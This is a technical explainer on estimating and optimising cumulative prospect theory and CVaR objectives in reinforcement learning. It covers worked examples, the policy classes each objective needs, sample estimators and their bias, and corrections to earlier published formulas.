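# Estimating and optimising cumulative prospect theory and CVaR objectives in reinforcement learning

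## What the two objectives measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from rewards. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The rewards in one episode add up to the return, R. A policy, with parameter vector θ, gives the probability of each action in each state. Because the environment and the policy can both be random, each policy has a distribution of returns. Training therefore needs an objective that reduces this distribution to one number to maximise. The standard objective is the mean, E[R].

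Expected return does not distinguish a policy that earns 1 in every episode from one that earns 100 in one episode out of a hundred and nothing in the rest, yet few people would be indifferent between them. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which comes from psychology, describes how people judge such gambles, including their biases. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance and insurance, is the mean of the worst outcomes, and it suits a designer who wants caution regardless of people's biases. Both can serve as static objectives, meaning the designer applies them once to the distribution of the whole return, rather than recursively at each step.

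### The CPT value

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to account for choices that expected utility theory, the standard economic model of decisions under risk, could not explain. Their first version distorted the probability of each outcome separately, and as a result it could rank a gamble above another that was at least as good in every respect. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, removed this defect by distorting cumulative probabilities instead: the chance of doing at least this well, or at least this badly. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, then put the return of a policy in the place of the gamble. The CPT value of a return R is

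C(R) = ∫₀^∞ w⁺( P(u⁺(R) > z) ) dz − ∫₀^∞ w⁻( P(u⁻(R) > z) ) dz.

The first integral covers gains and the second covers losses. For any non-negative random variable X, the integral of P(X > z) over z ≥ 0 equals the mean of X, so without w⁺ and w⁻ the formula would give the mean subjective gain minus the mean subjective loss. CPT instead distorts each tail probability before integrating, using w⁺ for gains and w⁻ for losses.

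The reference point x₀ separates gains from losses. It may be zero, the return of the system now in use, or whatever the people concerned regard as normal. The utility functions u⁺ and u⁻ then convert the size of a gain or a loss into subjective value. Tversky and Kahneman used a power form:

u⁺(x) = (x − x₀)^σ for x ≥ x₀, and u⁻(x) = λ(x₀ − x)^σ for x ≤ x₀,

with each function equal to zero on the other side of x₀. An exponent σ below 1 expresses diminishing sensitivity: the step from a gain of 10 to a gain of 20 matters more than the step from 110 to 120. A loss factor λ above 1 makes a loss weigh more than a gain of the same size.

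The weight functions w⁺ and w⁻ are increasing maps from [0, 1] to [0, 1] that leave 0 and 1 where they are. Tversky and Kahneman's form is

w(p) = p^η / (p^η + (1 − p)^η)^(1/η),

with one shape parameter η for gains and another for losses. At the values they estimated, the curve has the shape of an inverted S. It lies above the diagonal for small p and below it for moderate and large p, so that rare events count for more than their probability and likely events for less.

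The customary parameter values come from an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman offered 25 graduate students 56 two-outcome gambles over three one-hour sessions. From the students' choices, they inferred the guaranteed amount each student considered equivalent to each gamble. They fitted the curves to each student separately and obtained a median exponent of σ = 0.88 for both gains and losses, a median loss factor of 2.25, and a median η of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. As the theory predicts, 22 of the 25 students were risk-averse when gains were likely or losses unlikely, and risk-seeking when gains were unlikely or losses likely. The weight curve fitted well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, but Tversky and Kahneman noted that nearer the ends, people may greatly overweight a tiny probability or ignore it altogether.

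Their illustration shows how cumulative weighting works. A player rolls a die, receives the number shown (in dollars) if it is even and pays it if it is odd, so the outcomes are −5, −3, −1, 2, 4 and 6, each with probability 1/6. The best outcome, 6, has weight w⁺(1/6). The weight on 4 is w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6), the weighted probability of winning at least 4 minus that of winning more than 4. Similarly, the weight on 2 is w⁺(1/2) − w⁺(1/3). Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. At the median parameters, the weights on 6, 4 and 2 are 0.24, 0.10 and 0.08, and those on −5, −3 and −1 are 0.23, 0.12 and 0.10, compared with a true probability of 0.17 for each. The weights on 6 and −5 are therefore higher than their probabilities, and the other four are lower. The game has a mean of +0.5 and a CPT value of about −1.44. Loss aversion accounts for most of that gap, since the value would be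 about +0.27 with a loss factor of 1.

If both weight functions are the identity, the CPT value is an expected utility. *Stochastic optimization in a cumulative prospect theory framework*, by Jie, Prashanth and colleagues, shows that it is the mean return if the utilities are also linear, with a loss factor of 1 and the reference point at zero. The paper also shows that heavy tails can make the CPT value infinite. For example, a gain that exceeds z with probability 1/z² has a finite mean but an infinite CPT value under the weight function p^(1/3). This cannot happen when rewards are bounded and the number of steps is finite.

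### Value at risk and CVaR

CVaR needs only one parameter, the tail level α, for instance 5%. Value at risk (VaR), written q, is the α-quantile of the return: the smallest x for which P(R ≤ x) is at least α. CVaR at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns, or in loss terms the "average of the 100p% worst losses", as Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, put it. In symbols,

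CVaR_α(R) = q − (1/α) E[ max(q − R, 0) ].

The formula takes the threshold and subtracts the average shortfall below it, multiplied by 1/α. The scaling is needed because the average runs over all episodes, while only those in the tail have a shortfall. *Orlicz-Lorentz premia and Distortion Haezendonck-Goovaerts risk measures* (2025) lists Tail Value at Risk, Expected Shortfall and Average Value at Risk as synonyms for CVaR. Actuaries usually measure losses instead of returns and quote a confidence level near 1, so their 95% CVaR of a loss is minus the 5% CVaR of the corresponding return.

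VaR is older than CVaR and easier to explain, but it reflects only how often things go wrong. Wang, in *A Set of New Methods and Tools for Enterprise Risk Capital Management*, observed that doubling the largest loss can leave VaR unchanged. CVaR depends on the size of losses in the tail, but only through their average. Wang compared two portfolios that each lose 1 with probability of about 0.4. The first also loses 5 with probability 0.005, and the second loses 11 with probability 0.002. The mean of the worst 1% is a loss of 3 for both, although the second portfolio's worst case is more than twice as bad. CVaR is therefore risk-neutral within the tail, like the ordinary mean. It also does not depend on the size of returns above the threshold, so an agent could multiply its best returns by a thousand without changing its CVaR.

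### CVaR as a special case of CPT

The two objectives come from different disciplines, and yet CVaR is a CPT value with a particular choice of functions. Put the reference point at zero, let the utilities be the plain sizes of gain and loss, u⁺(x) = max(x, 0) and u⁻(x) = max(−x, 0), and choose

w⁻(p) = min(p/α, 1) and w⁺(p) = 1 − w⁻(1 − p).

Write F(z) for P(R ≤ z), the distribution function of the return. The weighted probability of a gain above z is then

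w⁺(1 − F(z)) = 1 − min(F(z)/α, 1),

and the weighted probability of a loss greater than z is min(F(−z)/α, 1), apart from isolated values of z that do not affect the integral. Now call G(z) = min(F(z)/α, 1). This G is itself a distribution function, the one that describes the worst fraction α of returns on their own: it climbs 1/α times as fast as F and reaches 1 at the quantile q. The CPT value becomes

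C(R) = ∫₀^∞ (1 − G(z)) dz − ∫₋∞^0 G(z) dz,

which is the mean of a random variable with distribution G. That mean is CVaR.

CVaR's weight function w⁻ rises linearly with slope 1/α until it reaches 1 at p = α, then stays there. It is continuous, but its derivative jumps at p = α. VaR is also a CPT value, and its weight function itself jumps from 0 to 1 at p = α. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) tabulates both weight functions and describes both as discontinuous. This is correct for VaR but not for CVaR, because the two pieces of the paper's CVaR formula meet at the join (which is at 1 − α, since the paper uses α for the confidence level). The weight function for a 5% CVaR has a maximum slope of 20, while Tversky and Kahneman's curve is infinitely steep at 0 and at 1.

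CVaR and VaR are distortion risk measures, which reweight cumulative probabilities with a single function and leave the outcomes unchanged. All such measures satisfy w⁺(p) = 1 − w⁻(1 − p), so the point that divides gains from losses does not affect how probabilities are weighted. Wirch and Hardy (2006), in *Distortion risk measures. Coherence and stochastic dominance*, proved that a distortion risk measure is coherent exactly when its distortion function is concave. Coherence is a set of consistency rules for risk measures, including the rule that the risk of two positions held together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. CVaR is therefore coherent, since its distortion function min(p/α, 1) is concave, but VaR is not, since its distortion function is a step.

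The same link describes people poorly. It requires w⁺(0.5) to lie below one half exactly when w⁻(0.5) lies above it, but Tversky and Kahneman found both below one half for all 25 of their students. A designer therefore cannot reproduce human judgement by adjusting CVaR's α or by using any other distortion risk measure. The gain and loss weights have to vary separately, which CPT allows.

### One gamble under three objectives

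A problem with a single decision is enough to set the objectives against each other. An agent chooses between two arms. The safe arm pays 0. The risky arm pays 10 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. The policy has one parameter: it picks the risky arm with probability θ. The return is therefore 10 with probability 0.1θ, −1 with probability 0.9θ and 0 the rest of the time. Its mean is 0.1θ. With the reference point at 0 and the median parameters, its CPT value is

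C(θ) = 10^0.88 · w⁺(0.1θ) − 2.25 · w⁻(0.9θ).

| θ | Mean | CPT value | 5% VaR | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.060 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.26 | 0.026 | 0.074 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.047 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 0.075 | −0.056 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.100 | −0.330 | −1 | −1 |

The mean is highest when the agent always gambles (θ = 1), and CVaR is highest when it never gambles (θ = 0). The CPT value peaks in between, at θ ≈ 0.26, and falls below zero once θ passes about 0.64.

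The peak comes from the weight functions. At θ = 0.26 the agent wins with probability 0.026, which w⁺ raises to 0.093, more than three times as much. It loses with probability 0.234, which w⁻ raises only to 0.282. At θ = 1 the probability of winning, 0.1, rises to 0.186, which no longer makes up for a 90% chance of a loss that is multiplied by 2.25. Gambling only occasionally makes a win less likely, and the weight curve inflates small probabilities proportionally more. No deterministic policy can reach the peak value, because the two arms on their own are worth 0 and −0.33.

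The peak occurs at a winning probability below 0.05, outside the range in which Tversky and Kahneman found that their curve fitted well, so its exact position depends partly on the formula as well as on the data. The choice of reference point matters even more. If the agent's users regard a return of −1 as normal, the safe arm becomes a sure gain of 1 and the risky arm a 10% chance of gaining 11. The risky arm is then better, with a CPT value of about 1.54 against 1.00 for the safe arm.

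The row for θ = 0.05 shows why CVaR must be defined precisely. The agent loses in 4.5% of episodes, just under the tail level, so VaR is 0. The worst 5% of returns consist of that 4.5% and another 0.5% that are zeros, and their mean is −0.90. A common shortcut, the mean of all returns at or below VaR, would give −0.045 because it includes every zero. The mean of the returns strictly below VaR would give −1. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, pointed out that definitions that agree for continuous distributions can differ when the distribution has jumps, and that the wrong one can lose coherence. Return distributions have such jumps in environments with few possible returns.

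The CVaR column is constant from θ = 1/18 upwards because losses of 1 fill the whole tail. An agent that starts at θ = 0.5 would therefore have a gradient of zero, even though the best policy is at θ = 0.

### The missing Bellman equation

Most algorithms for expected return rest on the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over actions a of E[ r + V(s′) ],

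where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. The equation lets an algorithm solve a long problem one step at a time. It holds because the mean has two properties: the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and the mean of a random mixture of situations is the average of their means. Lepel and Barakat trace the failure of the equation under CPT to the loss of this additivity and linearity.

Utility breaks the first property because the subjective value of a reward depends on what the agent has already earned, which the original state may not record. With the reference point at 0, a reward of −1 that follows a reward of 5 reduces a gain, but the same reward at the start of an episode is a loss and counts more than twice as much.

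The second fails for CPT because of probability weighting, and it fails for CVaR too. The policy's random choice in the example can be treated as a first step that leads to one of two states, "safe" with CPT value 0 and "risky" with CPT value −0.33. At θ = 0.26, the average of these values is −0.086, but the CPT value of the whole policy is +0.074. For CVaR at θ = 0.05, the two states have values 0 and −1, which average −0.05, but the CVaR of the whole policy is −0.90. An algorithm therefore cannot compute the value of the start from the values of the states that follow, for either objective. Whether a return of −1 belongs to the worst 5% depends on how often the agent does equally badly or worse elsewhere, and hence on the entire distribution of returns.

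A nested objective, which applies the distortion at each step to the value of the next state, has a Bellman equation. Prashanth and colleagues chose not to assume that structure and so gave up the equation. The nested objective also measures something different, because it distorts a series of one-step gambles, whereas the static objective distorts the total once. If the agent keeps the static CPT objective and includes its accumulated reward in the state, it can apply the utility function at the end of the episode. This removes the difficulty with utility, but not the one caused by distorting probabilities.

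## Which policies each objective requires

For expected return, the Bellman equation implies that a problem with finitely many states, actions and steps has an optimal policy that is both Markov and deterministic. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the time step, and a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation. CVaR can require a policy that also depends on the reward collected so far, and CPT can require both that and random choices. The designer has to decide before training whether the policy can use past reward and whether it can randomise, because an algorithm can only find policies that its parameters θ can represent.

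### Why the state is not enough

A two-step problem shows the difficulty for CVaR. In the first step, the agent receives a reward of −10 with probability 0.04 and 0 otherwise, and it reaches the same state either way. It then chooses between a safe action that gives a reward of 0 and a risky action that gives 4 or −2 with equal probability. The objective is the 5% CVaR.

If the agent has lost 10, the episode belongs to the worst 5% whatever happens next. CVaR is risk-neutral within the tail, so the agent should take the risky action for its mean of +1. If it has lost nothing, it should play safe, because losses of 2 from the risky action would fill the remaining 1% of the tail. This policy has a CVaR of −7.2. A Markov policy must behave the same way in both cases. Always taking the risky action gives −7.6, always playing safe gives −8, and no random mixture beats −7.6.

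### Why the accumulated reward is enough

For any objective that depends only on the distribution of the return, the agent needs to know only the state, the time step and the accumulated reward. Proposition 3 of Lepel and Barakat shows that for every policy that uses the full history, there is a policy using only these three quantities that has exactly the same return distribution.

The proof constructs the second policy from the first. Let π be a policy that uses the full history, and let Z_t be the reward accumulated before step t. The new policy takes each action as often as π does on average in the same situation:

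π̄_t(a | s, z) = P_π( a_t = a | s_t = s, Z_t = z ).

Both policies start from the same distribution of states, with Z₀ = 0. Suppose that at step t the pair (s_t, Z_t) has the same distribution under both. By construction, so does the triple (s_t, Z_t, a_t). The next state depends only on s_t and a_t, and the next accumulated reward is Z_t + r(s_t, a_t), so the pair at step t + 1 also has the same distribution. By induction up to the last step H, the return Z_H has the same distribution under both policies. The proposition assumes that state and action determine the reward, but adding intermediate states can convert random rewards to this form.

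The new policy may randomise even if π is deterministic, because π may act differently after two histories that lead to the same state and accumulated reward. Proposition 3 therefore shows what the policy must observe, but not whether it must randomise.

For CVaR, Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, had already reduced the problem to an ordinary one on an extended state space. The reduction uses another way of writing CVaR:

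CVaR_α(R) = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[ max(b − R, 0) ] }.

The maximum occurs at b = q, which gives the formula in the previous section. For a fixed b, the agent only has to minimise its expected shortfall below b, which is an ordinary expected-reward problem with a final penalty of max(b − Z_H, 0). Once the state includes the accumulated reward, this problem has a Bellman equation and a deterministic optimal policy. The remaining task is to find the best b. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same two-level structure for other static risk measures.

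When later rewards are discounted, the agent needs slightly more information. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) adds the discounted reward and the discount factor accumulated so far to the state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds a single statistic, called stock, and shows that the optimal policy for many objectives then does not need the time step.

For CVaR, a policy can instead track a risk level between 0 and 1, which describes how much of the tail still lies ahead on the current path. This bounded number is easier to divide into a grid than an accumulated reward. But Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, constructed a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every initial risk level α. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

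### Exponential utility does not remove the need

With undistorted probabilities, the policy does not need to track accumulated reward for some utility functions. One example is the exponential utility A + B·exp(Cx). Because exp(C(z + y)) = exp(Cz)·exp(Cy), the reward z already collected multiplies the exponential term for every future reward y by the same positive factor, so it does not change which continuation is best. Lepel and Barakat cite an earlier theorem that, among continuous increasing utilities, only affine and exponential ones have this property.

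Their Proposition 2 shows that probability weighting removes this exception. In their counterexample, the first step pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the second step, action A pays 0 or 2 with equal probability and action B pays 1 for certain. The utility is 1 − exp(−x/2). The weight function has slope 5 up to p = 0.1 and slope 5/9 after that, so it emphasises the best 10% of outcomes. Without the weights, B is better after either first reward. The best CPT values with the weights are as follows.

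| | Policy observes state and time | Policy also observes accumulated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.596 | 0.617 |
| Randomised | 0.616 | 0.625 |

The best policy never chooses A after a first reward of 0, and chooses it with probability 0.4 after a first reward of 1. It earns the highest possible return, 3, in exactly 10% of episodes, the share that the weight function favours. A Markov policy can reach that 10% only by also choosing A after a first reward of 0, when A may leave the agent with a return of 0. The best Markov policy loses only 0.009 here, but the example shows that no choice of utility function alone guarantees a Markov optimum under CPT.

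### When randomising helps

A randomised policy is equivalent to a lottery over deterministic policies. Drawing the action for every combination of time, state and accumulated reward before the episode starts does not change the return distribution, because each combination occurs at most once in an episode. The return distribution of a randomised policy is therefore a mixture, or weighted average, of the return distributions of deterministic policies.

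Randomising can help only if a mixture of return distributions scores higher on the objective than every distribution in it. This cannot happen if the objective is convex in the return distribution, because the mixture then scores at most the weighted average of the individual scores, and so no higher than the best of them.

CVaR is convex in this sense because, for a fixed b, the expression inside Bäuerle and Ott's maximum is linear in the return distribution, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. In the two-armed example of the previous section, CVaR is therefore highest at a deterministic policy, θ = 0. Diversification can still improve CVaR, because when two positions are held together, gains on one can offset losses on the other. A mixture selects only one of the positions at random, so it provides no such offset.

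Under CPT, the curvature comes only from the weight functions, because each tail probability of a mixture is the average of the tail probabilities of its parts. Mixing raises the value of gains where w⁺ is concave. It reduces the weight of losses where w⁻ is convex, which also raises the CPT value because losses are subtracted. An inverse-S curve is concave for small probabilities and convex for large ones, so it favours mixing when gains are unlikely or losses are likely. Tversky and Kahneman's students were risk-seeking in the same two cases. Both cases occur in the two-armed example, where the best policy is randomised.

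Prashanth and colleagues noted that an optimal policy under CPT need not be deterministic, citing an organ-transplant example from earlier work by Lin. Lepel and Barakat later gave a short proof, using the same weight function as in their other counterexample and utility equal to the gain. One action gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 0 or 1.5 with equal probability. Always choosing the first action has a CPT value of 1, and always choosing the second has a value of 1.08, but choosing the second with probability 0.2 and the first otherwise has a value of 1.19.

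### Which weight functions guarantee a deterministic optimum

Lepel and Barakat leave open whether any weight functions other than the identity always allow a deterministic optimum. The convexity argument shows that many do. Suppose w⁺ is convex and w⁻ is concave, and mix two return distributions in proportions λ and 1 − λ. For every z, the weighted chance of a gain above z is at most the λ-average of the two original weighted chances, and the weighted chance of a loss above z is at least that average. Integrating over z gives

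C(mixture) ≤ λ C(first) + (1 − λ) C(second).

Some deterministic policy on the reward-augmented state is therefore optimal when there are finitely many states, actions and steps. Weights of this kind, which include CVaR's, are pessimistic, meaning that they never weight the chance of a gain above its true probability or the chance of a loss below it. The argument holds for any reference point and any utilities, so a designer can keep loss aversion and still have an optimal deterministic policy.

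For weight functions with a continuous second derivative, this condition is also necessary. If w⁺ is not convex, it is strictly concave on some interval. Let l < m < h be probabilities in that interval. One arm pays a large prize with probability l and a small prize with probability h − l. The other pays the large prize with probability m. Both pay nothing otherwise, and the prizes can be chosen so that the arms have equal CPT values. If a policy picks between the arms by a fair coin toss, its chance of winning at least the small prize is halfway between h and m, and its chance of winning the large prize is halfway between l and m. Because w⁺ is strictly concave on the interval, the coin toss has a higher CPT value than either arm. The same construction with losses works if w⁻ is not concave.

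For smooth distortion risk measures, a deterministic optimum therefore always exists exactly when the distortion function is concave, which is also Wirch and Hardy's condition for coherence. This equivalence between deterministic optima and coherence can fail when the weight function jumps, as it does for VaR. VaR is not coherent, but randomising cannot improve it because the α-quantile of a mixture never exceeds the larger of the two original quantiles.

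Published versions of the argument concern risk measures rather than CPT. In *Dice-sion Making under Uncertainty*, Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016) found that deterministic decisions are optimal when the risk measure is "mixture-quasiconcave", meaning that a mixture is at least as risky as the less risky of its parts. Their result is for a single decision, but it still applies if that decision is the choice of a whole policy. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* (2022) proves a similar result for nested objectives. According to the paper, spectral risk measures, a family of pessimistic measures that includes CVaR, meet its condition. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) treats the static problem for this family, but assumes deterministic policies from the start.

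### Consequences for a neural network

A network whose only input is the state can miss the optimum however well it is trained. In the CVaR example at the start of this section, it can reach −7.6 but not the optimal −7.2. Adding the accumulated reward and the time step as inputs removes this limitation. This adds little computation for a network, but it considerably enlarges the problem for methods that compute an exact value for every augmented state.

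Lepel and Barakat ran a small experiment comparing a policy that observed the accumulated reward with one that did not. The first step pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a sure 1, an even chance of 0 or 3, and a sure 0. Over 20 runs of each comparison, the first policy did better under a utility that was neither linear nor exponential, but had no advantage under an exponential utility. These results support the claim about utilities when probabilities are undistorted, but they do not demonstrate the effect of probability weighting in Proposition 2. The paper reports the results as learning curves and does not state the size of the gap.

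In most of Lepel and Barakat's other experiments, the networks received the current state and at most a few earlier states, but not the accumulated reward. They report that Markov policies performed well in financial trading and simulated robot control. Because they did not train reward-augmented policies on those tasks, the results do not show how much adding the accumulated reward would have improved performance.

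Developers often deploy a trained policy by always taking its most probable action. This need not worsen CVaR, because some optimal policy is deterministic, but it can lower the CPT value. In the two-armed example, the optimal policy chooses the safe arm 74% of the time, so always taking the most probable action means never gambling, and the CPT value falls from 0.074 to 0. A training method that gradually removes randomness from the policy has the same effect, as does an architecture that outputs a single action.

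## Computing either value from sampled returns

The designer of a reinforcement learning agent usually has no formula for the distribution of its return, and so has to estimate either objective from a sample. With θ fixed, the designer runs the policy for n independent episodes and sorts the returns to get the order statistics R_(1) ≤ R_(2) ≤ … ≤ R_(n). The usual estimate of CVaR is a weighted sum of the order statistics, and the usual estimate of the CPT value is a weighted sum of their utilities.

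### The CPT estimator

The calculation treats each of the n sampled returns as an outcome with probability 1/n, then proceeds as Tversky and Kahneman did for the die game. Jie and colleagues give it as follows.

1. Sort the returns.
2. Compute u⁺(R_(i)) and u⁻(R_(i)) for each one.
3. Multiply each u⁺(R_(i)) by w⁺((n + 1 − i)/n) − w⁺((n − i)/n) and add up the results to get the total for gains.
4. Multiply each u⁻(R_(i)) by w⁻(i/n) − w⁻((i − 1)/n) and add up the results to get the total for losses.
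5. Subtract the losses from the gains.

This is exactly the CPT value of the empirical distribution, which gives probability 1/n to each sampled return. To see this for gains, take a level z between u⁺(R_(i)) and u⁺(R_(i+1)). Exactly n − i of the sampled gains exceed z, so the weighted tail probability is w⁺((n − i)/n) over the whole interval. The integral in the definition of the CPT value is therefore a sum of rectangles,

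Σ w⁺((n − i)/n) · [ u⁺(R_(i+1)) − u⁺(R_(i)) ], for i = 0, …, n − 1,

with u⁺(R_(0)) taken as 0. Each u⁺(R_(i)) appears twice in this sum, once with a plus sign and the factor w⁺((n + 1 − i)/n), and once with a minus sign and the factor w⁺((n − i)/n). Collecting the two terms gives the weight in step 3. The argument for losses is the same, starting from the worst return.

Suppose ten episodes give the returns −4, −2, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. The table uses a reference point of 0 and Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters. It also shows an older set of CPT weights and the weights for a 20% CVaR, both explained below.

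| Return | Subjective value | CPT weight (2018) | CPT weight (February 2016) | 20% CVaR weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −7.62 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.5 |
| −2 | −4.14 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −2.25 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | any | any | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 0.052 | 0.058 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.058 | 0.074 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.12 | 0.074 | 0.186 | 0 |
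| 10 | 7.59 | 0.186 | 0 | 0 |

With the 2018 weights, the gains add up to 2.07 and the losses to 1.82, so the estimated CPT value is about 0.26, compared with a sample mean of 1.5. The two returns of 1 have slightly different weights, but their order does not matter because only the sum of their weights affects the result. The return of 10 contributes 1.41 to the gains and the return of −4 contributes 1.30 to the losses, so a single episode supplies about 70% of each total.

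### The 2016 and 2018 weights

In the February 2016 version of their paper, Prashanth and colleagues used different weights for gains. Their sum stops at i = n − 1 and multiplies u⁺(R_(i)) by w⁺((n − i)/n) − w⁺((n − i − 1)/n). It therefore gives each return the weight that belongs to the next one up and omits the largest return. In the example, the return of 5 is weighted by 0.186 and the return of 10 is left out. The gains fall to 1.17 and the estimated CPT value to −0.64, so the policy appears worse than a guaranteed return of 0, although it is better under the correct calculation.

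The slides for Prashanth and colleagues' 2016 conference talk already contain the corrected weights, as does the September 2018 journal article by Jie and colleagues. The convergence proof in the journal article implies that the estimates with the erroneous and corrected weights differ by at most H · u⁺(R_(n))/n^h, where h is the Hölder exponent of w⁺ and H is the corresponding constant. For bounded returns, both estimates therefore converge to the same value. But h is only 0.61 for Tversky and Kahneman's gain curve, so ten times as many episodes reduce this bound by a factor of only about four.

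The February 2016 text has a second problem for anyone who copies its formulas into code. For returns with finitely many possible values, it adds the loss term to the gains, which contradicts its own definition of the CPT value. The journal article subtracts the loss term. In the example, the wrong sign would change the CPT value from 0.26 to 3.89.

### Two ways to compute CVaR

The direct estimate of CVaR is the mean of the worst αn returns. The 20% CVaR of the ten returns is the mean of −4 and −2, which is −3. If αn is not a whole number, the last return in the tail is weighted by the fractional part of αn. The 25% CVaR uses the two worst returns and half of the third, which is −1, so it equals (−4 − 2 − 0.5)/2.5 = −2.6.

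A selection algorithm can find the worst αn returns without sorting all of them. *Computing Estimators of a Quantile and Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Cao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports timings of sorting and selection methods on existing simulation data. In reinforcement learning, running the episodes usually takes far longer than sorting or selection.

The second way uses the formula behind Bäuerle and Ott's reduction, with the expectation replaced by a sample average:

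maximise over b: b − (1/(αn)) Σ max(b − R_(i), 0).

*Learning from a Biased Sample* (2022) credits this characterisation of CVaR to Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), and it is usually known by their names. For the ten returns and α = 0.2, the factor 1/(αn) is 0.5. A threshold of b = −4 gives −4, because no return falls below it. At b = −2, the only shortfall is 2, so the result is −2 − 0.5 × 2 = −3. At b = −1, the shortfalls are 3 and 1, which again gives −3, and at b = 0 the result drops to −3.5. The maximum is −3, as before. Every b between −2 and −1 attains it, because increasing b in this range raises the first term and the scaled shortfall equally.

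The smallest of these maximising thresholds, −2, is the empirical VaR, which *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) uses to estimate CVaR gradients.

Both methods give the same value, even when αn is not an integer. For a fixed policy, the mean of the worst returns is simpler. The Rockafellar-Uryasev form is useful when the policy is changing, because an optimiser can adjust b and θ together. It also leads to a linear program when the model of the environment is known.

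CVaR is a special case of the CPT value, so it does not need separate code. With CVaR's weight functions and plain gains and losses, the CPT estimator gives a weight of 1/(αn) to each return wholly inside the tail and 0 to each wholly outside it. This produces the last column of the table.

### Why both estimates are biased

An estimator is biased if its average over many repeated samples differs from the true value. The fraction p̂ of sampled returns above a given level is an unbiased estimate of the corresponding probability p, but if the weight function w is curved, w(p̂) is a biased estimate of w(p). By Jensen's inequality, the average of w(p̂) is less than w(p) if w is concave over the range in which p̂ varies, and greater if w is convex there.

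An inverse-S curve is concave and very steep near 0, so the CPT estimate gives rare events too little weight on average. Suppose a large gain occurs with probability 0.001 and the designer samples 100 returns. With η = 0.61, the gain's true weight is w⁺(0.001) = 0.0145. About 90% of samples of this size do not contain the gain, so the estimate gives it a weight of 0 and undervalues the policy. About 9% contain it once, so the estimate gives it a weight of w⁺(0.01) = 0.055, almost four times the true weight, and greatly overvalues the policy. The average weight over all samples is 0.0054, little more than a third of the true weight.

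The estimate of the overall CPT value can be too high or too low, because underweighting rare gains lowers it and underweighting rare losses raises it. Where the weight curve is convex, the estimate overweights likely gains and likely losses. The estimate will tend to be too high for a policy that accepts a small chance of a large loss in return for a modest, likely gain, and too low for one that accepts frequent small losses in return for a small chance of a large gain.

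Prashanth and colleagues described their estimate as biased in the February 2016 text but did not say in which direction. A reviewer for ICML, the machine learning conference that published the paper, objected that the text did not discuss this bias clearly and suggested the term "asymptotically unbiased", which the journal version uses. The term means only that the bias disappears as n grows.

For CVaR, the bias is always upward, so the policy looks safer than it is. In the Rockafellar-Uryasev form, the sample average is unbiased at any fixed b, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out, but the estimator then chooses the b that maximises this average on the same sample. The average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages, so on average the estimate is at least the true CVaR. The same paper also claims that there is no bias when the threshold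 is optimised on the same sample as the policy, but this does not follow for the estimated value of CVaR. *Stochastic approximation of CVaR-based variational inequalities* (2020) describes the sample estimate more accurately as "biased, but consistent".

A designer who wants a cautious estimate can choose b on one half of the returns and compute the average on the other half. That average is unbiased for the chosen b, and no b can give more than the true CVaR, so the estimate is either correct or too low on average.

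Actuaries have measured this bias. Kim and Hardy (2007), in *Quantifying and Correcting the Bias in Estimated Risk Measures*, worked with losses, where the same bias makes the estimate understate the tail. They used a known bound on averages of order statistics to show that this happens for any continuous loss distribution. The bound requires the sampled values to be identically distributed, but not necessarily independent.

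They also worked out the case of a uniform distribution on (0, 1). In terms of returns, the true CVaR is α/2, and the estimate exceeds it by (1 − α)/(2(n + 1)) on average. With α = 5% and n = 100, the true value is 0.025 and the average estimate is 0.0297.

Kim and Hardy then simulated three loss models, drawing 20,000 samples of each size and taking the mean of the worst 5% of losses in each sample. For a ten-year put option on a lognormal asset, samples of 200 losses gave estimates that were 2.7% too low on average, with a standard deviation of 16.9% of the true value. With 1,000 losses per sample, the estimates were 0.5% too low on average and the standard deviation was 7.4%. The bias was much smaller than the random error and shrank faster as the sample size grew. In a harder test, they estimated the mean of the worst 1% of a fat-tailed Pareto loss from 200 values, which leaves only two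 in the tail. The bias was about 6% and the standard deviation about 32%.

A bias of this size matters more when a designer compares many policies than when they evaluate only one. The bias is larger where the tail is more variable, so it favours the policies with the most uncertain worst cases.

### Checks on the code and the sample

The simplest check on the CPT estimator is to set both weight functions to w(p) = p and leave gains and losses untransformed, with a loss factor of 1 and a reference point of 0. It must then return the sample mean, as Jie and colleagues note. In the example, the 2018 weights give 1.5, but the February 2016 weights give 0.5 because they leave out the return of 10.

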